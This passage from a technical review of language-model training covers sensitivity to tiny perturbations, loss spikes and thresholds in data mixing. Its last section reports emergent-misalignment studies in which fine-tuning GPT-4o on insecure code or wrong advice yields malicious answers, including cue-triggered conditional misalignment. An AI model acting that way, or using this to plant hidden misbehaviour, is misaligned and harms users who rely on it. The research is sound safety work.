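Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 76.8 million parameters on web text for 5,000 steps. At ten checkpoints, 500 steps apart, they made two copies of the model and slightly changed the weights of one. The change was in a random direction, and in the main tests its length was a hundred-thousandth of the length of the weight vector. Both copies then trained on the same batches in the same order, so any later difference between them came from that change.

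In other runs they changed the optimiser's memory instead of the weights. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight in the opposite direction to the first average and divides the step by the square root of the second. Suppose a weight has the same value in two copies of the model and its current gradient is zero in both, but its average past gradient is 0.01 in one copy and −0.01 in the other. AdamW will lower the weight in the first copy and raise it in the second. The state of a training run therefore includes both averages as well as the weights.

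### The sensitivity score

Training two copies from every checkpoint is slow, so Liu and colleagues devised a score that takes about as long to compute as 14 training steps. It is related to the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast a small difference grows over K steps:

exponent = (1/K) × ln(size of the difference after K steps / size at the start)

A difference that grows tenfold over 100 steps has an exponent of 0.023. If the difference shrinks, the exponent is negative.

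The score is based on how one AdamW step transforms a tiny random change to the weights, calculated with derivatives. The change alters the gradient by an amount that depends on the Hessian, and the altered gradient enters both running averages, which alter the next update. Weights, gradients and squared gradients have different units, so the score combines the relative changes in the weights, the update, and the scaling that AdamW applies to each weight. For the small model, the calculation runs for three rounds, and the change is shrunk back to a standard size between rounds. The score is the logarithm of the growth in the last round, divided by three.

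Scores ranged from 0.163 at step 4,000 to 1.116 at step 2,000, corresponding to growth by factors of about 1.6 and 28 in the last round. Liu and colleagues use the score only to rank checkpoints. They compute it on a single batch with the loss landscape held fixed, and a different batch can change it considerably.

### A sensitive and a stable checkpoint

To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues compared the updates of the two copies 200 steps after the change. They divided the length of the difference between the updates by the length of the unchanged copy's update. The result was 0.960 for copies made at step 2,000 and 0.039 for copies made at step 4,000. If the two updates were equally long, the angles between them would be about 57 and 2 degrees.

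The table compares the copies after 1,000 steps. Greedy text is what a model writes when it always picks the most probable next token.

| Comparison of the two copies | Copied at step 2,000 | Copied at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, relative to their length | 0.39–0.40 | Below 0.015 |
| Top-1 disagreement | About 27% | 1–1.5% |
| Greedy texts that stayed identical | 0% | 75% |
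| Benchmark answers that stayed the same | 87% | 99% |

The average loss on held-out text differed by at most 0.06 nats, the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms. The contrast between the two checkpoints remained after 2,000 steps.

### How equal loss can hide different predictions

Many of the changed predictions were near-ties. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.30 and a rival 0.29, and a small disturbance swaps these probabilities. The top prediction changes, but the loss at that position rises by only ln(0.30/0.29), or about 0.034. At another position, a similar swap may favour the correct token and lower the loss by the same amount. Over thousands of positions, these changes largely cancel.

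The margin is the gap between the two highest logits. The top token can't change unless some logit moves by at least half the margin, which is only 0.017 in this example. The top token therefore changes first at positions with small margins.

The effect grows in generated text, because one different token changes the context for every token after it. If each token had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing, about 53 per cent of 64-token texts would stay identical. A model that is almost equally likely to refuse a request or comply with it could switch in the same way, although Liu and colleagues did not test safety behaviour.

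### Learning rate as a simpler explanation

Two more seeds showed the same contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring checkpoints, but the high-scoring checkpoints always came earlier, when the learning rate was higher. The next table sorts the six checkpoints by learning rate, calculated from the published schedule. The last column gives the median difference between updates after 200 steps, across changes to the weights and to each running average.

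| Seed | Step | Score | Learning rate | Difference between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | High | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.957 |
| 1 | 2,000 | High | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.960 |
| 3 | 3,500 | High | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.236 |
| 1 | 4,000 | Low | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.039 |
| 2 | 5,000 | Low | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.021 |
| 3 | 5,000 | Low | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.022 |

Apart from a near-tie among the largest values, the difference shrinks steadily as the learning rate falls. Across the ten checkpoints of the first run, the difference had a correlation of 0.984 with the learning rate and 0.640 with the sensitivity score. Liu and colleagues also paired checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with nearly equal learning rates and losses. The higher-scoring checkpoint in each pair was hardly more sensitive, with a median gap of 0.003. When they predicted the response of a held-out seed, adding the score to simpler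 measurements improved two of the four predictions and worsened the other two.

The experiment is good evidence that sensitivity varies a lot within a run, but weak evidence that the score detects anything beyond the learning rate and the stage of training.

### Distance between weights is a poor guide

A small change made while the learning rate is high can move the final weights a long way without taking them to a different low-loss region. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models and replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch at step 200 of 9,536, just as the learning rate peaked. They repeated the experiment with eight seeds.

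The distance between the final weights of the altered and unaltered runs was 44 per cent of the distance between two runs with different seeds. The loss barrier was only 3 per cent of the barrier between seeds (0.148 against 4.93). The distance was almost the same whether the new row contained fluent prose or random characters. The models had measurably learned the inserted passage 50 steps later, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this at the end of training. They did not measure top-1 disagreement, so the two runs could still have differed on many individual predictions.

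Copies with closer weights can also produce less similar outputs. In a trial by Liu and colleagues that combined Muon and AdamW, copies made at step 2,000 ended up with weights one-sixth as far apart as those of copies made at step 250. Yet only 40 per cent of their greedy outputs were identical, compared with 59 per cent for the step 250 copies.

### A smaller effect in OLMo-1B

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a version of OLMo with 1.485 billion parameters, which they trained for another 2,000 steps on general text. Top-1 disagreement averaged 2.27 per cent after 200 steps and 2.30 per cent after 1,000. About 64 per cent of texts generated by greedy decoding were still identical after 1,000 steps, and the copies gave different answers to between 0.4 and 1.3 per cent of questions on three benchmarks.

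The effect may have been smaller in OLMo for reasons other than model size. Its peak learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fortieth of the small model's, and it had already completed pretraining. This rate is closer to those used in fine-tuning, so the OLMo result is probably a better guide than the 27 per cent figure to how a tiny change would affect fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning runs with different seeds usually see their data in different orders, which disturbs them at every step. In the Muon and AdamW trial, which used the same OLMo model, training the copies from step 1,000 on different batches produced 8.7 per cent disagreement after 200 steps. A single small change to the weights or the optimiser's memory produced at most 1.9 per cent. Data order may therefore affect how much fine-tuning runs vary far more than a tiny initial difference does.

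### The cost of stabilising training

Damping the updates during sensitive periods can keep the copies close together. Liu and colleagues chose four 500-step windows with high scores in the small model's run. In those windows, they lowered the learning rate, reduced the weight of past gradients in AdamW's averages and capped each update's size.

For copies made at step 2,000, this reduced top-1 disagreement after 200 steps from 35.7 to 0.83 per cent. The share of identical greedy texts rose from 0.8 to 88.3 per cent. But validation loss at the end of training rose from 3.919 to 4.030 nats. Stronger damping kept the copies even closer together but raised the loss to 4.143.

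Most of the benefit came from the damping itself rather than its timing. When Liu and colleagues applied equally strong damping where the gradient was largest, disagreement fell to 0.76 per cent with almost the same final loss. Timing the damping by the sensitivity score reduced the difference between updates by only another 7 per cent, averaged over all ten checkpoints. The 200-step test also took place within one of the damped windows, so it does not show that the finished model would vary less under fine-tuning.

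### Perturbing the fine-tuning run itself

Kwok and colleagues applied the copy-and-perturb method to fine-tuning. They usually perturbed one copy by adding a small step computed from a single batch. Different data orders would normally push the copies at least as far apart as this perturbation does, so the loss barriers they measured are a lower limit on the spread between ordinary runs.

Networks trained from scratch were most sensitive at the start of training. Changing a single weight in one copy of a 20-layer image classifier before training was enough to send the copies to different low-loss regions. The same kinds of change had much less effect half a per cent of the way through training. A longer learning-rate warm-up also made training steadier. Neither the loss barrier between the copies nor the distance between their weights grew exponentially, contrary to what simple theories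 of chaos predict.

Kwok and colleagues pretrained their own image classifiers and found that longer pretraining made fine-tuning less sensitive to small changes in the weights. They pretrained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, or the reverse. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, changes of up to 1 per cent of the scale of the initial weights produced barriers of no more than about 0.01. When it started from a checkpoint 0.24 per cent of the way through pretraining, the barriers were more like those in training from scratch.

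Language models did not always follow this pattern. MultiBERT is a set of repeated pretraining runs of BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps on five language tasks. On two of them, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (deciding whether one statement follows from another), the last checkpoint gave the highest barriers. It was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, at 91 per cent on QNLI against 84 per cent for the earliest. So the checkpoint with the best average result can also be the one most easily diverted to a different solution.

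Kwok and colleagues saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B on GSM8K. They started from checkpoints taken after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and later checkpoints led to higher barriers. Kwok and colleagues suggest a connection between this trend and catastrophic overtraining.

Barriers also varied among four vision transformers, so the difference is not simply one between images and language. The transformer with an extra round of training on labelled photographs had barriers about ten times as high as a model of the same size without it. Kwok and colleagues averaged only two runs for each fine-tuning result, so the direction of these trends is more reliable than their exact size.

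### Why late checkpoints can look steady or unsteady

Late checkpoints were the least sensitive to small perturbations in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, but the most sensitive when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B. The difference in learning rates could explain this. Liu and colleagues continued each checkpoint on its original schedule, so the late ones trained at a low rate. Kwok and colleagues used the same peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for every OLMo checkpoint, so the late ones did not benefit from a lower rate. The late checkpoints were probably also sharper, so a model that is steady at the end of pretraining may not stay steady during fine-tuning.

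Fine-tuning often discards the optimiser's two running averages too. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), these averages take up twice as much space as the weights, and leaving them out of a checkpoint can cause loss spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

Resetting the averages doesn't remove differences in the weights, which can affect later training even when two models initially give identical outputs. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model and a copy with different weights that computed the same function were trained for another 2,500 steps. When AdamW's averages were reset in both, the copy's final perplexity was 0.277 higher. Keeping the averages, and converting the copy's to match its new weights, reduced the gap to 0.058.

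### The missing link to the edge of stability

Liu and colleagues did not measure how far any checkpoint was from the edge of stability. The sensitive checkpoints came while the loss was falling smoothly, so loss spikes do not explain their sensitivity. A rough measure of curvature had a correlation of only 0.216 with how much the copies later differed.

A connection is still plausible. Cai and colleagues found that language models leave the edge once the learning rate has fallen far enough, so the sensitive checkpoints may have been at the edge and the stable ones away from it. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports several Hessian eigenvalues between 5 and 14 per cent above the stability limit in a small transformer at the edge of stability. On a fixed quadratic loss, a difference between two copies along those eigenvalues' directions would grow by 10 to 28 per cent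 at every step. But the steepest directions in the transformer kept changing order, so the growth might not accumulate. Measuring sharpness and the spread between copies at the same checkpoints would test the connection.

### Equal loss before fine-tuning, different results after it

Differences between base models that don't show up in their pretraining loss can affect fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* describes 278 small transformers that learned geometric facts about cities and differed only in their pretraining seed. Their final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another. After fine-tuning on angles between cities in the same region, their accuracy on combinations of cities from different regions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised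 best.

Top-1 disagreement would not have identified the good models either. The researchers trained a poor model to imitate a good model's predictions, which raised the two models' top-1 agreement from 81 per cent to about 84 per cent, but the poor model's accuracy after fine-tuning stayed at 7 per cent. Training it to copy the good model's internal representation raised that accuracy to 28 per cent. A tiny change at a sensitive checkpoint may affect later fine-tuning through internal representations, in which case neither the loss nor a count of changed predictions would reliably reveal the effect.

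## Loss spikes during pretraining

The checkpoints that Liu and colleagues found most sensitive were from a period when the loss was falling smoothly. Loss spikes are an easier instability to see, because they can raise the training loss to many times its usual level. Developers have recorded hundreds of spikes in large pretraining runs and understand several of their causes. But no published study appears to have fine-tuned matched checkpoints from runs with and without a spike, so the evidence on later fine-tuning is indirect.

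### How Adam produces a spike

Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. As gradients shrink, v shrinks too, so a gradient of a given size produces a larger step. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can cause a spike even when the curvature never changes. When Adam minimised ½x², whose curvature is always 1, the loss fell steadily and then shot up, at learning rates far below plain gradient descent's limit of 2. The loss jumped whenever the learning rate divided by √v reached about 38. This matches Adam's stability limit at β₁ = 0.9, which is 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent.

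Runs at the edge of stability often cross the stability limit and quickly return. A loss spike develops when a run stays past the limit, which can happen because v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, reacts slowly. With the default β₂ = 0.999, v falls by at most 0.1 per cent per step, so it can be much larger than the current squared gradient. It starts to rise only when the squared gradient exceeds it.

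Suppose the gradient is a hundredth of √v when the run crosses the limit, and the displacement from the minimum then grows by 10 per cent a step. The gradient takes about 48 steps to reach √v, while v keeps falling, and by then the loss on a quadratic is 10,000 times higher. After that, v still rises slowly, because with β₂ = 0.999 the gradient must be about 32 times √v to double v in one step. Once the gradient is large enough, v jumps, the steps shrink and the loss comes back down. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient 4.6 times √v would double v in one step, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that lowering β₂ reduces spikes.

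Because fine-tuning usually resets v, a model can be on the verge of such a spike in pretraining without taking the problem into fine-tuning.

The network's design also affects how easily gradients surge. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running signal called the shortcut. In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) showed that each layer can multiply the gradient passing backwards through it by at most 1 plus a term that grows with the layer's weights and shrinks as the shortcut gets larger. Over 48 layers, a factor of 1.05 compounds to about 10, and a factor of 1.2 to more than 6,000. A common way of setting the initial weights makes the shortcut very small in the early layers, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 in a model 4,096 units wide. Raising that standard deviation to nearly 1 prevented spikes in their models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

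### Rounding errors in the output layer

Sometimes the loss never recovers from a spike. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied runs that looked healthy for most of training before their loss rose permanently. They call these failures time-bomb spikes and trace them to low-precision arithmetic in the output layer, which computes the logits.

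Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Plain gradient descent keeps the average of the output layer's weights over the vocabulary fixed, because the gradients for all the tokens sum to zero. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the updates no longer cancel and the average logit drifts. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but developers usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart. If two tokens have logits of 1 and 0, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second. Adding 1,000 to both logits makes them both round to 1,000, so the tokens become equally likely.

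Chen and colleagues tested this by changing only the precision of the output layer in models with 28 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens (about 570 per parameter). Runs that used bfloat16 throughout the output layer failed first. Runs that stored the layer's weights in 32 bits but calculated in bfloat16 failed later, and runs that used 32 bits for both stayed stable with all five seeds. The logits grew in the fully 32-bit runs too, which is strong evidence that rounding turned the growth into a failure. However, the peak learning rate was 0.1, far above normal, so large models at ordinary settings may behave differently.

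Penalising large logits, recentring the output weights after each step, and training the output layer without Adam's rescaling all prevented the failures and kept the rounding error small.

Drift in the output layer is in the model's weights, so resetting the optimiser does not remove it. A checkpoint saved shortly before a time-bomb spike could look healthy and still be fragile when fine-tuned in low precision. This is a prediction, since Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their models.

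### Whether unusual data are to blame

A few tokens can account for most of a spike's height. At the peak of one spike in a 162-million-parameter model, the highest loss was 610 nats, on the end of the word "Commandery". When Chen and colleagues replaced the preceding "Command" with a comma, the loss on the same target fell to 12.7. Leaving out the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes from a run but made the model learn less well. Skipping whole batches and restoring an earlier optimiser state only delayed the next spike.

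The same data can also be harmless to a slightly different model. The spikes in these experiments appeared in models whose normalisation layers had no adjustable scale, and adding one made training smooth in all five matched pairs of runs. While training PaLM, Google's developers had earlier found that replaying the same batches from different checkpoints did not reproduce the spikes.

The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that the loss of a 375-billion-parameter model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The engineers repeatedly resumed training from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. They then resumed from step 196,000, and the run passed the same point, on the same data, without trouble. This suggests that unusual data may trigger a spike but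 are not enough to cause one on their own.

### Spikes across a family of models

*K2-Horizon* applies one definition of a spike to the pretraining of six models. It measures how far each loss is from a running median, in units of the run's typical fluctuation. A spike begins when the loss is more than five units above the median and ends when the loss stays less than two units above it for three steps.

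Engineers can respond to a loss spike with a restart, which resumes training from the latest checkpoint, or a rollback, which resumes from an earlier one. Both discard the steps taken after that checkpoint, so many spikes are not part of the training that produced the final model. In the table, "phase" refers to one of two pretraining stages that use different data mixes.

| Model | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Share of spikes in first 40% of run |
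|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 46% |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 43% |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 52% |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 67% |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 49% |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 62% |

The 7B model had more spikes than any other, and the 36B model had the fewest of the five smaller models, so spikes did not simply become more common with size. Some of the discarded spikes are repeats of one event. At one point the engineers resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times.

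The learning-rate schedule probably explains when the spikes occurred. The 0.9B model's learning rate fell gradually, and nearly all its spikes came early. The other models kept their peak rate throughout pretraining, and their spikes continued to the end. This fits the idea that spikes are more likely near the stability limit, although the K2 team did not measure sharpness. The 375B model then trained at lower rates for 57,000 steps of midtraining and had 12 spikes, ten of which barely passed the threshold.

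In the analysis of the 375B run in *K2-Horizon*, gradient size gave very little warning of loss spikes. The odds of a spike nearly doubled when gradients over the previous ten steps were one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale), but gradients 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably predict spikes. The increase in the last ten steps may even be the start of the spike itself. Bai and colleagues propose a different predictor, the rescaled curvature along the gradient, which forecast spikes better than the largest eigenvalue did in their tests.

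A model can also change suddenly while its loss curve stays smooth. Early in midtraining, the 3.7B model's scores fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 15 on GSM8K, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested.

### Which spikes do lasting damage

Half of the spikes kept in phase 1 of the 375B run lasted four steps or fewer. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), from the Ling team at Ant Group, reports that such narrow spikes usually have little effect on performance, while wide ones can harm performance and stability. The team trained a 290-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A wide spike can upset the balance between experts, and the imbalance then tends to grow. A spike could plausibly cause lasting damage this way even after the loss recovers, but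 the paper doesn't measure the damage.

When a wide spike first occurred, the Ling team's system skipped the update, saved the data and retried the step. If the spike came back, it lowered the learning rate for that step. With these measures and others to balance the experts, the team saw no wide spikes in the run.

Huawei's Pangu team designed its model to prevent spikes. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a 135-billion-parameter model that trained on 13.2 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its layers normalise their outputs as well as their inputs, and the outputs start smaller in deeper networks. This keeps each layer's contribution small relative to the shortcut, much as Takase and colleagues recommend.

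To show how much spikes harm a model, the Pangu team trained two 13-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens. The model with the usual normalisation had large spikes and scored 0.675 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The model with the new normalisation trained smoothly and scored 0.693. It also scored higher on a group of English benchmarks (0.45 against 0.42) and a group of Chinese ones (0.54 against 0.52). These gaps don't reliably measure the damage from spikes, because the new normalisation could have improved the model in other ways.

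### Fifty runs and two outliers

Runs that differ only in their seed make a fairer comparison. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set the initial weights and which examples went into each batch. For each size and benchmark, they looked for models whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average.

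They found two, both with 410 million parameters, and these were also the only two of the fifty runs with loss spikes. Their accuracy dropped suddenly during training, and they finished below the other eight models of that size on a combined score from four benchmarks of science questions, everyday physics and word prediction. The damage was unequal. A regression that predicted each run's final score gave a value of −2.80 standard deviations for one and −0.57 for the other.

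The spikes may have been a symptom of an earlier problem. Van der Wal and colleagues grouped the checkpoints into five states, using statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. Long before their accuracy fell, the two outlier runs had entered one of these states too early and failed to make the usual move to the next. This was not a useful early warning, because predicting a run's final score took at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

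The other 48 runs had consistent average scores, but by the end of training, agreement between seeds on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. So even without spikes, the pretraining seed considerably affects individual predictions.

### The spike at the start of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can be unstable whatever happened in pretraining. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. As is common, they reset Adam's averages and started a new learning-rate schedule. Fine-tuning was unstable for the first few steps, and mixing in web text slightly reduced the instability.

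The reset itself could contribute. On the first step, Adam moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Momentum, which normally raises the stability limit, also takes time to build up. According to Bai and colleagues' formula, with β₁ = 0.9, it raises the limit by a factor of only 1.9 on the first step, about 12 on the tenth, and 19 in the long run. Warm-up keeps the learning rate low during these early steps.

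Kotha and Liang suggest that this instability is one reason why ordinary fine-tuning makes poor use of data. When they used a single schedule and did not reset the optimiser, 4 million tokens worked as well as 2.8 to 9.9 times as many in ordinary fine-tuning. They also moved the learning-rate decay to the end of the run, so avoiding the reset may account for only part of the gain. They add that a model can overfit a dataset this small even with perfect optimisation.

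The second phase of the 375B run began in a similar way, with the old weights, a reset optimiser, a new warm-up and a new data mix. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1 and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of phase 2, though some of that gap comes from the change of data. After the restart, the model needed 4.6 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, down from 13.8 in phase 1. In this case, a history of spikes did not make further training less stable, though the new data may have helped.

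### What a spike should do to later fine-tuning

A narrow spike caused by Adam's slow average should have little effect on later fine-tuning. Its immediate cause disappears when fine-tuning resets the optimiser, and the weights may have returned to the region they left. If the spike catapulted the weights into a flatter region, the quadratic estimate predicts that the same fine-tuning update will cause less forgetting.

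A wide spike could have the opposite effect if it leaves the weights in a sharper region or disturbs the balance between experts. A model damaged this way also has less to forget during fine-tuning, so a test should compare final pretraining losses, as Watts and colleagues did.

Spikes could also increase spread, but mainly between base models. In the earlier example, displacement grew a hundredfold before v began to respond. A small difference between two copies of the model along the same direction would grow by the same factor, so the copies could come out of the spike with different weights. Separate fine-tuning runs from one of those copies could still give consistent results.

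The ten public 410-million-parameter models from van der Wal and colleagues could be used for a first test that takes little compute, but only two of them spiked, and both were weaker before any fine-tuning. A better experiment would copy a model just before a spike, let one copy go through it, and prevent it in the other by briefly lowering the learning rate. Both copies would then train on the same data until their losses matched. Fine-tuning each copy with at least ten seeds would measure both the average shift and the spread. Repeating the experiment at several spikes would show whether the result depends on their width.

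## Critical fractions of training data

The mix of training data can also produce a boundary. One kind of data may have almost no visible effect on a model's knowledge or behaviour until its share of the mix passes some threshold. The sharpest example involves factual knowledge.

### A threshold for learning facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, generated biographies of 320,000 fictional people, with five facts about each, such as birth city and employer. They mixed the biographies with web text in different proportions and trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of each mixture. They tested what percentage of the facts each model could recall. Random guessing would get 0.44 per cent right.

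| Biographies' share of the data | Facts recalled | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% | 0.0 points |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 points |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 points |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 points |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 points |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 points |

The change was more abrupt in a model with 410 million parameters trained on four times as many biographies. It recalled almost none of the facts at shares up to 30 per cent, but about 80 per cent of them at 40 per cent.

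Longer training did not remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long at a share of 20 per cent, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, but recall stayed near zero. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the threshold doesn't come from counting only exact answers. The pattern held at peak learning rates from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻³, which suggests that this boundary is largely unrelated to the stability of training steps.

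Above the threshold, the standard deviation hardly changed while the average rose, so the standard deviation fell from 38 per cent of the average at a share of 30 per cent to 5 per cent at a share of 45 per cent. Relative to how much the model had learned, runs therefore differed most just above the threshold. This is weak evidence because there were only three seeds, and it covers variation between training runs, not between later fine-tuning runs.

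### Why limited capacity produces a jump

Gu and colleagues compare allocating a model's capacity to packing a knapsack. The model can store only so much information, so an ideal model would use each bit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose facts make up a share r of the training data, and each fact appears with probability p within that share. Storing one more bit about the facts lowers the total loss by rp.

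The alternative is to use that bit on web text. If M is the capacity already used on web text, and the loss on web text falls as a constant plus A/M^α, then one more bit lowers the total loss by (1 − r)αA/M^(α+1). The facts are worth storing only if

rp > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

All the biographies appear equally often, so they all become worth storing at the same share r of the training data. Below that share, the ideal model stores none of them, even if it has room for them all. Raising r from 25 to 40 per cent doubles r/(1 − r), and so doubles the value of the facts relative to web text.

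Because web text offers diminishing returns, larger models have lower thresholds. For small shares, the threshold should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1), where M is model size. Gu and colleagues estimated α as 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. When they measured how often a fact had to appear for models of different sizes to learn it, the exponent was 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

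The argument also implies that removing some facts can help a model learn the rest, because each remaining fact appears more often. When the biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data, the 410-million-parameter model recalled 0.4 per cent of the facts about 1.28 million people. At the same share, it recalled 1.2 per cent with 800,000 people and 39.8 per cent with 720,000.

Real datasets are less uniform than these biographies. If some facts appear more often than others, each crosses the threshold at a different share, and the total number learned may rise smoothly. The same could be true of a behaviour that a model learns from many kinds of example.

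### Emergent misalignment and the share of bad data

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers, then asked it 44 questions designed to draw out misaligned behaviour. A grader counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was incorrect, but insecure code had to make up 75 per cent of the data to cause even mild misalignment. In both cases, misalignment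 stayed at zero at low shares of bad data, then rose as the share increased, which looks like a threshold.

The model had begun to change at a much smaller fraction of bad data. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. This feature was already substantially more active with 5 per cent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

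A second GPT-4o study gives conflicting accounts of its results. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples in each of four subjects, with between 10 and 90 per cent of the answers incorrect. Their discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers at 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data, but their results section calls the effect of those shares insignificant. They describe the curves as showing a noticeable decline in moral alignment only above 75 per cent incorrect data in finance, health and law, and no decline in coding.

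Ouyang and colleagues also name 50 per cent correct data as a turning point, but the curves they describe change gradually and level off as the data improve. Their result for fully correct data comes from GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the step from there to 10 per cent incorrect data combines the effect of bad data with that of fine-tuning itself. The evidence for a threshold at 10 to 25 per cent is therefore weak.

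### How scoring can create a threshold

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that misalignment rates depend on the few questions most studies use, the choice of judge and the cut-offs. Commonly, the judge is another language model that scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 and is coherent.

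A cut-off like this can make a steady decline look like a jump. Suppose a model's alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and each addition of bad data lowers the average by the same amount. As the average falls from 90 to 60, the misalignment rate (the share of answers scoring below 30) rises only from zero to 0.1 per cent. It then reaches 2 per cent at an average of 50, 16 per cent at 40 and 50 per cent at 30.

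The choice of questions matters even more in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless conversations. On the usual questions, no more than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned at any share of insecure code up to 90 per cent. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned with 20 per cent insecure code in the training data, and 25.0 per cent with 90 per cent. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 31.2 and 43.3 per cent.

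The published shares therefore depend heavily on the test:

| Experiment | Bad data | Where misaligned answers appear | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Health advice | 25% | Zero, then a rise |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | 75% | Zero, then a mild rise |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Finance, health and legal advice | Above 75% | Slope |
| Dubiński and colleagues, usual questions | Insecure code | Almost none up to 90% | Nearly flat |
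| Dubiński and colleagues, with a coding cue | Insecure code | Already present at 5% | Slope |

Averages can also hide differences between individual questions. With the coding cue, misalignment appeared abruptly beyond a certain share on some questions, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models with different seeds at three of the shares, and the differences between the peaks and the low points were too large to be noise.

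The benign data may explain why insecure code had so little effect on the usual questions in this experiment. Wang's team mixed secure and insecure answers to the same kind of coding request, so the format of a request did not indicate which kind of answer would follow. In the later experiment, the bad examples were all code and the good ones were all conversation, so a model could learn to misbehave only when a prompt looked like code. But in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding unrelated conversations to bad financial, medical and sports advice only slightly reduced misalignment on ordinary questions, and the subject of the advice mattered far more.

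### Bad data in pretraining

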